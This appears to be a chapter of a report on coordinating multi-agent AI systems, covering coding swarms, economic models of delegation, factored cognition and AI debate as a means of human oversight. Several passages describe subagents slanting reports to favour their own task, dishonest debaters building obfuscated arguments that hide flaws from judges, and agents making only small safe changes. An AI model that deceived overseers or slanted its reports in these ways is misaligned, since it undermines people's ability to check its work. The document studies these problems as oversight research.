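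The best-known coding swarms of 2026 started with much of this work already done. Thoughtworks' *Coding agent swarms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's agents, which wrote a compiler for the C programming language, and the agents of the coding company Cursor, which built a web browser, could both rely on detailed existing specifications. Cursor's next large project was a database engine compatible with SQLite, and its agents worked from SQLite's 835 pages of official documentation (*Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, 2026). A specification that long settles thousands of questions that agents would otherwise have to ask each other, so these projects are weak evidence about swarms that build something new.

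Even a long specification leaves the internal design open. The Decoder reports that two of Cursor's planning agents sometimes built the same idea in different places and ways, without knowing about each other. Cursor therefore had its agents record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision references the document, and the compiler checks that reference. When two planners have contradicted each other, another agent merges their documents, and the change reaches dependent code through the references. Agents can therefore revise this interface during the job without working out which other agents to tell.

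### Budgets and prices

Some agents affect each other only by using the same limited resource, such as tokens or a person's review time. An orchestrator can then either fix how much each agent uses or set a price and let each agent decide. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which method is better when the worker will learn how difficult the work is but the planner has to choose the quantity or price beforehand. If the planner knew everything, both methods would give the same result.

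Suppose an orchestrator can tell a fact-checking agent either to check 20 claims or to keep going until the next check would take more than 3,000 tokens. The source is equally likely to be easy or hard. The 20th check takes 2,000 tokens in an easy source and 4,000 in a hard one, and each check takes 100 tokens more than the one before. With the limit of 3,000 tokens per check, the agent checks 30 claims in an easy source and 10 in a hard one.

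Whether the price or the quota is better depends on how quickly extra checks lose their value. Suppose the 20th check is worth 3,000 tokens to the orchestrator. If each further check is worth 20 tokens less than the last, the best numbers of checks are about 28 and 12. The price gets close to these and beats the quota by an average of 4,000 tokens. If each further check is worth 400 tokens less, the best numbers are 22 and 18, and the quota is better by 15,000 tokens.

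For curves like these, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price is

σ²(C″ − |B″|) / (2C″²)

where σ² is the variance of the marginal cost (here, the tokens that the next check takes), C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises and |B″| is how fast the marginal benefit falls. Quantities are better when the benefit falls off faster than the cost rises.

Tightly coupled work usually has such a benefit curve. Weitzman gives the example of a factory system short of a special ball bearing. The loss is far greater than the value of the missing bearings, because everything that needs them has to wait. Extra bearings, by contrast, would only sit in storage. An agent writing definitions that five other agents are waiting for is in the same position as the bearing factory, so it should have a fixed target.

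Prices work better when many agents do interchangeable work. Suppose n agents with unrelated sources divide the same checking job, so that each agent's checks become harder n times as fast. In the case where the quota was better by 15,000 tokens, the price's advantage becomes 5,000 − 20,000/n tokens, which is positive for more than four agents. Agents with hard sources stop early while those with easy sources continue, so more of the checking goes to the easy sources and the total varies less. Having more agents doesn't help if all the sources turn out to be hard at once.

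Companies rarely use internal prices to manage their own divisions. Weitzman mentions that Ford and General Motors tried them on a small scale and went back to ordinary planning. Prices are also difficult to use with language models, because an agent can follow a price only if it can estimate how many resources its next step will use. A scaffold, by contrast, can enforce a token limit whether or not the model cooperates.

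### Passing exceptions up

Workers can also decide routine cases themselves and pass only unusual ones to an expert. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement in 2000. If workers pass on a share e of their jobs, and helping with each one takes the expert a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a job, one expert can serve 1/(he) workers. With h = 0.1, an orchestrator in the expert's role can serve 200 workers if they pass on 5% of their jobs, but only 50 if they pass on 20%. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (2014) surveys later research, including some early evidence from real firms that it matters how work is divided between workers and experts.

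A few reports can provide much of the benefit of full communication. In the example of two agents writing neighbouring chapters, suppose their sources are unrelated (r = 0). Each agent reports how rich its source is only if the source is unusually rich or thin, and the orchestrator passes the report to the other agent. If neither agent reports anything, each knows the other's source is fairly ordinary.

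Communicating raises the payoff in proportion to the share of the variance in richness that the reports explain. Agents coordinate on what they both know and respond separately to the rest, so each unit of variance that becomes common knowledge adds the same amount to the payoff.

| An agent reports if its source is this far from average | How often it reports | Share of the gain from full communication |
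|---|---|---|
| Any distance | 100% | 100% |
| More than 1 standard deviation | 32% | 80% |
| More than 1.5 standard deviations | 13% | 52% |
| More than 2 standard deviations | 5% | 26% |

The arrangement works only if the worker can tell that a case is exceptional. An agent that writes 3 April as 03/04 notices nothing odd about it, so it doesn't report it, and the dependency between its work and other agents' work goes unnoticed.

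### Reports from agents that favour their own part

Passing exceptions up also depends on honest reports. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, modelled a company where people slant their reports to get their own way. In their model, the company often should not centralise even when coordination is very important, contrary to what many managers and economists believed.

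A company has two divisions. The first division's profit, measured from its maximum, is

π₁ = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, and θ₁ describes local conditions that only the first manager knows. The first term is the loss from a decision that doesn't suit those conditions. The second term is the loss from decisions that don't match, and δ is the importance of matching. The second division's profit has the same form. The managers' local conditions are independent of each other.

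Each manager weights their own division's profit by λ and the other's by 1 − λ, where λ is between ½ (caring about both equally) and 1. Under centralisation, the managers report to a headquarters that makes both decisions to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, they send each other one message at the same time, then each makes their own decision. Nobody can verify a message or commit in advance to how they will use one.

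A biased manager exaggerates in both cases, but for different reasons. Headquarters compromises between the divisions, and at δ = 1 it gives the first division's conditions a weight of only 0.6 in that division's own decision. A manager who wants a higher weight overstates how unusual local conditions are. Headquarters expects this, so a manager can credibly report only a rough range. As matching becomes more important, headquarters compromises more and the managers exaggerate more.

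Under decentralisation, each manager exaggerates in reports to the other to pull the other's decision closer. As matching becomes more important, the other manager becomes more willing to adjust anyway, so each has less reason to exaggerate. The table uses the formulas of Alonso and colleagues to calculate the share of the variance in local conditions that the reports leave unexplained when managers have a mild bias (λ = 0.6).

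| Importance of matching, δ | Reports to headquarters | Reports to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

Headquarters always receives better information, but this advantage nearly disappears when matching is very important. The managers still know their own conditions exactly, which headquarters never does. Decentralisation is therefore better at any finite, positive δ when λ is above ½ but below 17/28 (about 0.61), and at any level of bias when δ is small enough. Centralisation is better only when both the bias and the need to match are large.

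The difference between letting managers decide and letting headquarters decide can be small. At δ = 1 and λ = 0.6, losses are 4.9% above those of a fully informed planner if the managers decide and 5.4% above if headquarters does. If managers care only about their own divisions (λ = 1), losses are 25% above the planner's when the managers decide and 15% above when headquarters does.

At λ = ½, as team theory assumes, everyone reports honestly and the two arrangements do equally well, so the result gives no reason to decentralise a team of agents that share one goal. But a subagent told to make its own chapter as good as possible may behave more like a biased manager and overstate how much space its source deserves. Companies find this bias hard to remove because they want managers to work hard for their own divisions. A designer of agents can at least try to remove it by telling every subagent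 what the whole job is for.

Software can also avoid two restrictions in the model. An orchestrator can open a worker's full record instead of relying on its report, and a script can commit in advance to a fixed way of using reports. Alonso and colleagues note that centralisation is never worse than decentralisation in models where the organisation can make such commitments.

### Planners and workers at Cursor

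Cursor's engineers first tried to do without a planner, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent change it at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. The engineers then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods without progress.

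The next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for specific areas. Each worker completed a task without contacting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and any new cycle started fresh. With this design, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in about a week.

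The planners probably helped, since agents finally took responsibility for large tasks. But Lin describes a series of engineering attempts, not a controlled test. The new design also added regular fresh starts, which helped in the ledger tests without a planner. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle" and that the prompts mattered more than the model or the scaffold.

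Cursor later changed its mind about who should settle merge conflicts. In January, Lin reported removing an "integrator" agent that handled conflicts and quality control, because it slowed the others down and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. By July, Cursor considered workers bad at this, since they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own, and it assigned conflicts to a neutral agent. The higher rate of changes may explain the reversal. According to The Decoder, the earlier browser swarm saved about 1,000 changes an hour and the new swarm 1,000 a second.

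*Cursor Agent Swarms* reports that conflicts over the most contested file fell from 7,771 under the old design to 47 under the new one, and the finished engine shrank from 64,305 lines of code to 9,908. The old swarm had evidently duplicated a lot of work. Cursor changed several things at once, though, including the design documents, the neutral agent and a way of breaking up oversized files, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

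### A message board for finding software flaws

A message board lets agents tell each other about dependencies between their tasks that no planner knew of. Alonso and colleagues describe a similar arrangement among people at General Motors in the 1920s. The company's president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while the divisions kept control of their own decisions.

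Reading the board takes more effort as the group grows. If every agent posts ten messages and reads everyone else's, each agent reads 440 messages in a group of 45 and about 100,000 in a group of 10,000. Agents may also fail to use the board to divide up the work. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light), even though the agents could communicate.

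Anthropic had better results in a search for security flaws that it described in August 2026. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the code.

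| With the model Claude Mythos Preview | Communicating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core directories |

The communicating agents used about four times as many tokens and found almost thirteen times as many flaws. They found flaws at a roughly constant rate, which implies about 64 by the time they had used 6.5 million tokens. But around half of their findings were outside the core directories, where the independent agents weren't told to look. That leaves about 32 in the core directories, compared with 21 for the independent agents. With such small numbers, chance could explain much of the difference, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in tokens per flaw in those directories.

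The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the forum helped. The communicating agents could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, which might have been a large advantage even without communicating. They also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and a forum could plausibly make both more useful. To separate the effect of communication from that of free search, Anthropic would need a third group of agents that could search anywhere but not communicate.

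The communicating agents found 266 flaws, including 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Adding the independent search would have raised their total only to 275, for another 6.5 million tokens. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the communicating agents' search adds far more to the independent search than the reverse.

This task is also easy to share, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. One agent's work affects another's mainly when both find the same flaw, since the second find adds nothing. Agents can also benefit from using each other's tools.

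### Building a game together

In Anthropic's second task, the agents did depend on each other. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tested five models and three prompts. The first prompt told the agents only to form teams, the second specified the teams, and the third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

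Anthropic measured what fraction of the agents' proposed changes made it into the main version of the game. It also measured code sharing, the average proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by the agent's own share of each file. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that works only on files no one else edits scores zero.

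| Models | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and far fewer in larger swarms | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, since most agents kept to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but left most of them unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly because they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

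Parnas would recommend each agent keeping to its own files if each file hid one difficult decision behind a good interface. This removes conflicts over files, but the parts of the game still have to fit together, and these measures can't show whether they did. A high merge rate doesn't mean the product is good, since all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people.

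The chief executive made little difference, and neither did the prescribed teams. The scaffold probably matters more than an agent's title, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Cursor's experience with planners. Cursor's workers received one task at a time from agents that only planned, and a judge ended each cycle. Anthropic's chief executive had the same forum and tools as the other agents and, as far as Anthropic describes, no way to enforce an assignment.

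### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI combined several of these arrangements in September 2026. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents worked in groups of different sizes and could message only agents in their own group. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once.

People made the main decisions about what to work on. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and it encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

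Later, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The winning group, which received this kind of guidance, reached its solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check a computer-verifiable version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

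Keeping the groups apart stops one early idea from spreading to everyone, which matters when the agents are copies of one model and already tend to think alike. Occasional summaries still let each group use what the others have learned. Similarly, in Simon's building, heat moves quickly within each room and slowly between rooms.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. They must have spent most of their effort working separately. Most of them also can't have read most of the messages, because even at 100 tokens each, the messages would total 270 million tokens, far more than an agent could usefully read.

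OpenAI doesn't describe how the winning group was organised, such as whether it had planners or how an agent chose which messages to read. It also reports no comparison with a smaller group or with agents that couldn't communicate. The solution shows that a group of 10,000 agents can succeed, but not that it needed that many or that they had to communicate. Few others could afford to run the comparison, as executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

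### Varying the degree of central control

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much central control is best. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the amount of central control in small steps, with the same model and five agents throughout. Their setting d runs from 0 to 1. At d = 0, a controller receives the whole question, plans, chooses workers and reviews their results. At d = 1, the question goes to agents that each decide whether to answer it, split it or forward it to another agent.

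Between these ends, a coordinator splits the question into pieces and sends each piece at random to the centralized or the decentralized system. For d up to 0.5, the pieces are very small and go to the decentralized system with probability 2d. For d above 0.5, the pieces are larger and go to the decentralized system with probability 2d − 1.

The table shows the average share of correct answers. The decentralized agents could use experience from earlier questions, which came from the BBH benchmark unless the table lists another source.

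| Questions | Whole question, centralized (d = 0) | Small pieces, almost all centralized (d = 0.0001) | Best setting between the ends | Whole question, decentralized (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, with experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
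| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| SMFR (financial reasoning) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings, 13 of which were between no coordination and a full central plan. One of those 13 did best in five of the six cases, but if all 15 settings were equally good, that would happen by chance about five times in six.

The sizes of the gains are better evidence, but they seem to come largely from splitting the question rather than from mixing two kinds of control. At d = 0.0001, almost every piece still goes to the centralized system, yet accuracy was much higher than at d = 0 on every set except AIME. On SMFR, this setting was the best of all. On MMLU-Pro with experience from BBH, the best setting sent every piece to the decentralized system. Peng and colleagues agree that mixing need not be the cause, but they can't isolate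 the effect of splitting either, because the way the system executed the pieces and combined the answers also changed.

Smaller pieces also made accuracy more consistent from run to run. In all six cases, the variance was 1.1 to 4 times as high with larger pieces as with smaller ones.

The coordinator in this study assigned pieces at random, without considering which depended on each other. A designer who knew the dependencies could instead give tightly linked pieces to one planner and the rest to separate workers, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

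## Can a hard question be answered by workers who each see only a part of it?

In factored cognition, no worker sees all the evidence, not even the one who gives the final answer, so it takes splitting further than most agent products do. The research non-profit Ought ran the best-known experiments on it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* examines whether people can solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from workers who don't know the big picture.

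Ought was interested in this because, if people write out their thinking in small steps, a model can learn to imitate the steps, and developers can then run it many times to answer questions that no single person could. A later tutorial by Ought, also called *Factored Cognition*, contrasts "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the steps of reasoning, with "outcome-based" ones, in which they supervise only the final result. Supervising the steps is attractive when nobody can tell whether the final result is right.

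### A tree of short tasks

Ought starts from the questions that someone with a computer can answer in 15 minutes. This person probably can't answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, since there isn't time to learn the field. Now suppose they can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer appears immediately. Each copy may consult 100 copies of its own, and so on.

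| Levels of helpers | Workers, including the first | Total thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 101 | 25 hours |
| 2 | 10,101 | 2,525 hours |
| 3 | 1,010,101 | about 126 working years |

The total working time grows quickly, but each worker still has only 15 minutes. A worker who delegates all 100 tasks has nine seconds for each, including writing the question and reading the reply.

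In *Humans consulting HCH*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version with no limit on the number of levels. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for the title.

Nobody can build HCH, but developers could approximate it. They might train a model to predict Hugh's unaided answers, then train a second to predict his answers when the first model helps him, and add a level each round. Ideally, the final model would give the answers Hugh would reach after an enormous amount of thought, through steps he would endorse.

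### One question through the tree

Suppose someone asks whether free buses reduced car traffic in a town. The worker at the top of the tree splits this into three questions for workers with different documents.

1. How much did car traffic change? The traffic report shows that it fell by 12% in the year after the town abolished fares.
2. Did more people take the bus? The operator's figures show 30% more passengers.
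3. Did the town do anything else that year to keep cars off the road? The council minutes mention no new tolls, parking charges or road closures.

The top worker concludes that free buses probably worked. But according to page 14 of the minutes, the council moved the traffic counter from the main road to a side street in June, which could explain the whole fall in the traffic count. The third worker read this but left it out, because moving a counter doesn't keep cars off the road. The first worker would have understood why it mattered but never saw the minutes.

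If the top worker had also asked whether the town changed how it measured traffic, the third worker would have mentioned the counter. But the top worker would have had to think of that question without seeing either document.

When no one can foresee which pages need to be read together, a large tree can check every combination. If the documents have 400 pages, it can give each pair of pages to a separate worker and ask whether anything on one page changes the meaning of the other. One of the workers would then see the traffic figures next to the note about the counter. This takes 79,800 workers. Finding facts that matter only when three pages are read together takes about 10.6 million. Labour is free in HCH, so it can use this many workers, but a company paying for tokens usually can't afford to.

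### What the answers have to carry

Team theory makes the requirement precise. Let Y be the correct answer to the top question, Eᵢ the evidence in branch i, and E₋ᵢ the evidence in all the other branches. The worker in branch i sends up a short answer Mᵢ, which can depend only on Eᵢ and the question it received. The answer loses nothing if

P(Y | Mᵢ, E₋ᵢ) = P(Y | Eᵢ, E₋ᵢ)

In words, someone who knows everything in the other branches would learn as much about Y from branch i's short answer as from its full evidence. If this holds for every branch, and any combination of evidence is possible, the top worker can do as well as someone who has read everything.

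The third worker answered the question about the buses truthfully and completely, but the answer fails this test because anyone who had the traffic figures would change their mind after reading page 14. The difficulty is that the condition depends on E₋ᵢ, which the worker doesn't see.

Factored cognition can still work when some information is lost, as long as the best final answer stays the same. Follow-up questions also help, because the first reply doesn't have to cover every possible use. But something in that reply has to give the asker a reason to follow up, and "no new tolls, parking charges or road closures" wouldn't lead anyone to ask about traffic counters.

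### Ought's experiments with people

In a progress update, Ought (2018) reported on two kinds of experiment. In Relay, people worked on mathematics and programming puzzles one after another. Each had ten minutes before leaving notes and code for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four of the puzzles.

Each puzzle got about 70 minutes on average, which is short for difficult puzzles, and 15 of the 40 had fewer than five attempts. Ought reported no comparison with one person working for 70 minutes, so the result doesn't show how much the handoffs hurt performance. Relay also let each person read all the notes so far, so it tested the effect of short working times more than the effect of seeing only part of the problem.

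Mosaic, the other experiment, used a real tree of questions. Over two months, groups of seven to ten people met for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, a worker had 90 seconds per question. Problems that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few.

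Ought expected that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also found that the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting the length of messages, for example to 400 characters in and out.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with quotes, either directly or through subclaims. Another expert chose quotes to rebut each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

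| What the judges evaluated | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the cutoffs for passing after seeing the data, to keep false claims from passing. With three other sets of cutoffs, accuracy for the full trees ranged from 55% to 67%. The judges disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought couldn't tell whether the deeper trees were better than quotes alone.

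The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Remarks elsewhere in the review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the rebuttal could use only short quotes, and none was enough to correct the impression. According to Ought, many false claims looked more than 60% likely from the quotes alone but would have looked less than 10% likely to someone who had read the full review.

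Ought suggested using larger trees and letting the expert write rebuttals in their own words. Such rebuttals would probably have fixed this example, because the expert who wrote the rebuttal had read the whole review. In a tree where nobody has read everything, perhaps no one would know what to rebut.

### Insight and accumulating errors

Some problems seem to need one mind that holds all the parts at once. A mathematician may think about a problem for months before noticing that two half-forgotten facts fit together. Nobody in the tree has months to think, and a worker who knows one of the facts may never receive a question that brings it to mind.

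Supporters can reply that some workers in the tree can write down definitions and partial results for others to consult, and some can decide which approach to try. In principle, a large enough tree can run any algorithm, because each worker can do one step and pass on the current state, as the agents did in the million-move Towers of Hanoi. But people gave those agents the algorithm, and we don't yet know whether workers with 15 minutes each could discover a good way to attack an unfamiliar problem. Ought's experiments were too small to settle this.

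Another objection is that a big tree has many chances to go wrong. The harm depends on how workers combine the answers. Suppose that in two trees, each worker makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, and each worker above the bottom level relies on three helpers. In the first tree, the final answer is right only if every worker is right. In the second, the three helpers give separate evidence on a yes-or-no question, and the worker above them goes with the majority. Their evidence agrees when none of them makes a mistake.

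| Levels of helpers | Workers | Final answer wrong if every step must be right | Final answer wrong with majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 13 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 40 | 33% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 121 | 70% | 1.0% |

With majorities, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the worker at the top. Majorities help less when the evidence is mixed, because if two helpers should say yes and one no, a single mistake can reverse the result. A designer can also make the first kind of tree safer by having several workers answer each question and vote, although this doesn't remove mistakes that copies of one model share.

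### Flaws that nobody can locate

A person can't inspect a tree with a million workers. AI debate, proposed in 2018, is meant to avoid this problem by exploring only one path through the tree. One model defends an answer by dividing it into subclaims, and an opponent chooses which subclaim to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. The method works if the opponent can find the weak subclaim.

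Elizabeth Barnes showed in 2020 that an opponent sometimes can't find the flaw in a dishonest debater's argument, and she called such arguments obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the honest debater can't find the false one, even when both know there is one. This has happened in practice, in debates between people about physics problems.

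For example, suppose an enormous number is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because none of the smaller candidate factors divides it and none of the larger ones does either. The opponent knows that one of these subclaims is false, but can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor is. Someone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the list of candidates.

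If the opponent guesses wrong, the debate continues on a true subclaim and the dishonest debater wins. The judge can't distrust every argument that an opponent says has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. A factored-cognition tree has the same weakness if it divides a question into parts that its workers can answer plausibly but not reliably.

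### Debates that reward robust arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the opponent has to do. In their protocol, a prover, Alice, divides the claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice must pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example of the enormous number, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of one half. Alice can't say which probability is too low without knowing where the factor is, so Bob wins without finding the flaw.

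The disadvantage is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose it has 100 steps, all true and all necessary, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, Bob's numbers give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right, though each is off by just one percentage point. Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change a little. If no such argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim. An honest Bob can still win on average against false claims, using roughly as much computation as Alice.

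A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem of an early version. Stability now refers to each subclaim's own (marginal) probability, not its probability given the other subclaims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes about the subclaims, or choose one subclaim to debate further.

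Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. If Alice says that only 50 support the claim, a single lie could change the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he would object that the argument is too sensitive.

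If every level of the debate is as robust as in the first case, Bob has at least a 1/4ᵈ chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom of d levels. With three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give Bob a 95% chance of catching a lie at least once. A person judges one small claim per debate, compared with 99³ claims, or nearly a million, if they had to judge everything at the bottom of the tree.

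This protocol works on every individual question, whereas the earlier one is guaranteed to work only on average. It also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which Li and colleagues expect to make training harder.

They also prove that if Bob has a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie at each level (ρ is 4 in the example), no protocol that treats human judgements as a black box can find a flaw with substantially fewer than ρᵈ queries. When all q subclaims must be true, ρ equals q, and the debate is no more efficient than searching the entire tree. This matters less in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof, than in a long legal or historical argument that depends on every step.

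All these results assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly. Ought's film-review judges often disagreed about such claims, so a good protocol would still need a reliable way to combine their judgements. The theorems also don't show whether training real models in this way would make them honest.

### From GPT-3 to recursive calls

EleutherAI, a research group, tried decomposition early on with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was bad at even simple arithmetic, so the researchers divided calculations into steps to help it do ones it otherwise couldn't. Arithmetic suits decomposition very well, because people already know how to divide it and each step needs only a few digits from the previous ones.

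In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic studied how splitting a question into subquestions affects a model's explanations. A model that writes out its reasoning may have reached its answer in some other way. One test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably relied little on the written reasoning. By this kind of measure, explanations were considerably more faithful when the model answered subquestions in separate contexts than when it reasoned in one continuous text. Using separate contexts preserved only some of the accuracy gained from step-by-step reasoning. A worker that sees just one subquestion has no information about which final answer would be convenient, so it can't easily slant its reply to fit.

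Recursive language models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in 2025, use the same idea to read very long inputs. The text stays outside the model's context, as data in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text, cut out pieces and call itself on them. With this method, models handled inputs about a hundred times longer than their context windows.

This is less strict than Ought's trees, because the model at the top can look at any part of the text for itself. In the bus example, it could search all the documents for "counter" in a second, but it would still need a reason to search for that word.

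### Four agents with different facts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which the decisive facts were spread across several agents. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents are helping a company choose between two candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Anna, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent therefore sees three points for Anna and one for Ben, but together they have three for Anna and four for Ben.

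In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

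The agents could talk freely, so the failures came from how they used the channel. Anthropic found the same pattern that psychologists have found in human groups. Members settle on what everybody already knows, and either don't mention what only they know or don't insist on it once a consensus forms. For most of the models, a message channel therefore didn't make up for splitting the evidence.

Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would have its own risks, because an agent that gives more weight to unusual reports will also give more weight to false ones. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

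For a small hidden profile, it might work better if all the agents listed every fact they have before any of them stated a preference. Each would then know as much as the single agent did. This is harder when each agent has read forty pages and can pass on only half a page, because the point in Ben's favour looks unimportant to the one agent that knows it, and that agent might leave it out.

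## How do splitting and central planning affect human oversight?

Like the worker at the top of a factored-cognition tree, a person who oversees many agents has to judge the work from parts and summaries because the full record is too long to read. Splitting and central planning differ in which parts the overseer sees, how much damage one agent can do, and how easily a person can stop the work.

### Small pieces and the links between them

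Splitting a job makes each piece easier to check. A reviewer can compare half a page of figures with the forty-page source they came from, but checking a single agent that read ten sources means following a record of several hundred pages.

The designer can also limit each worker to the access its part requires. A worker that reads invoices doesn't need permission to pay them, and a worker that prepares a database change can test it on a copy. If a worker makes a mistake, it can damage only what it has access to. A single agent that does the whole job needs all the permissions, and it usually holds them throughout.

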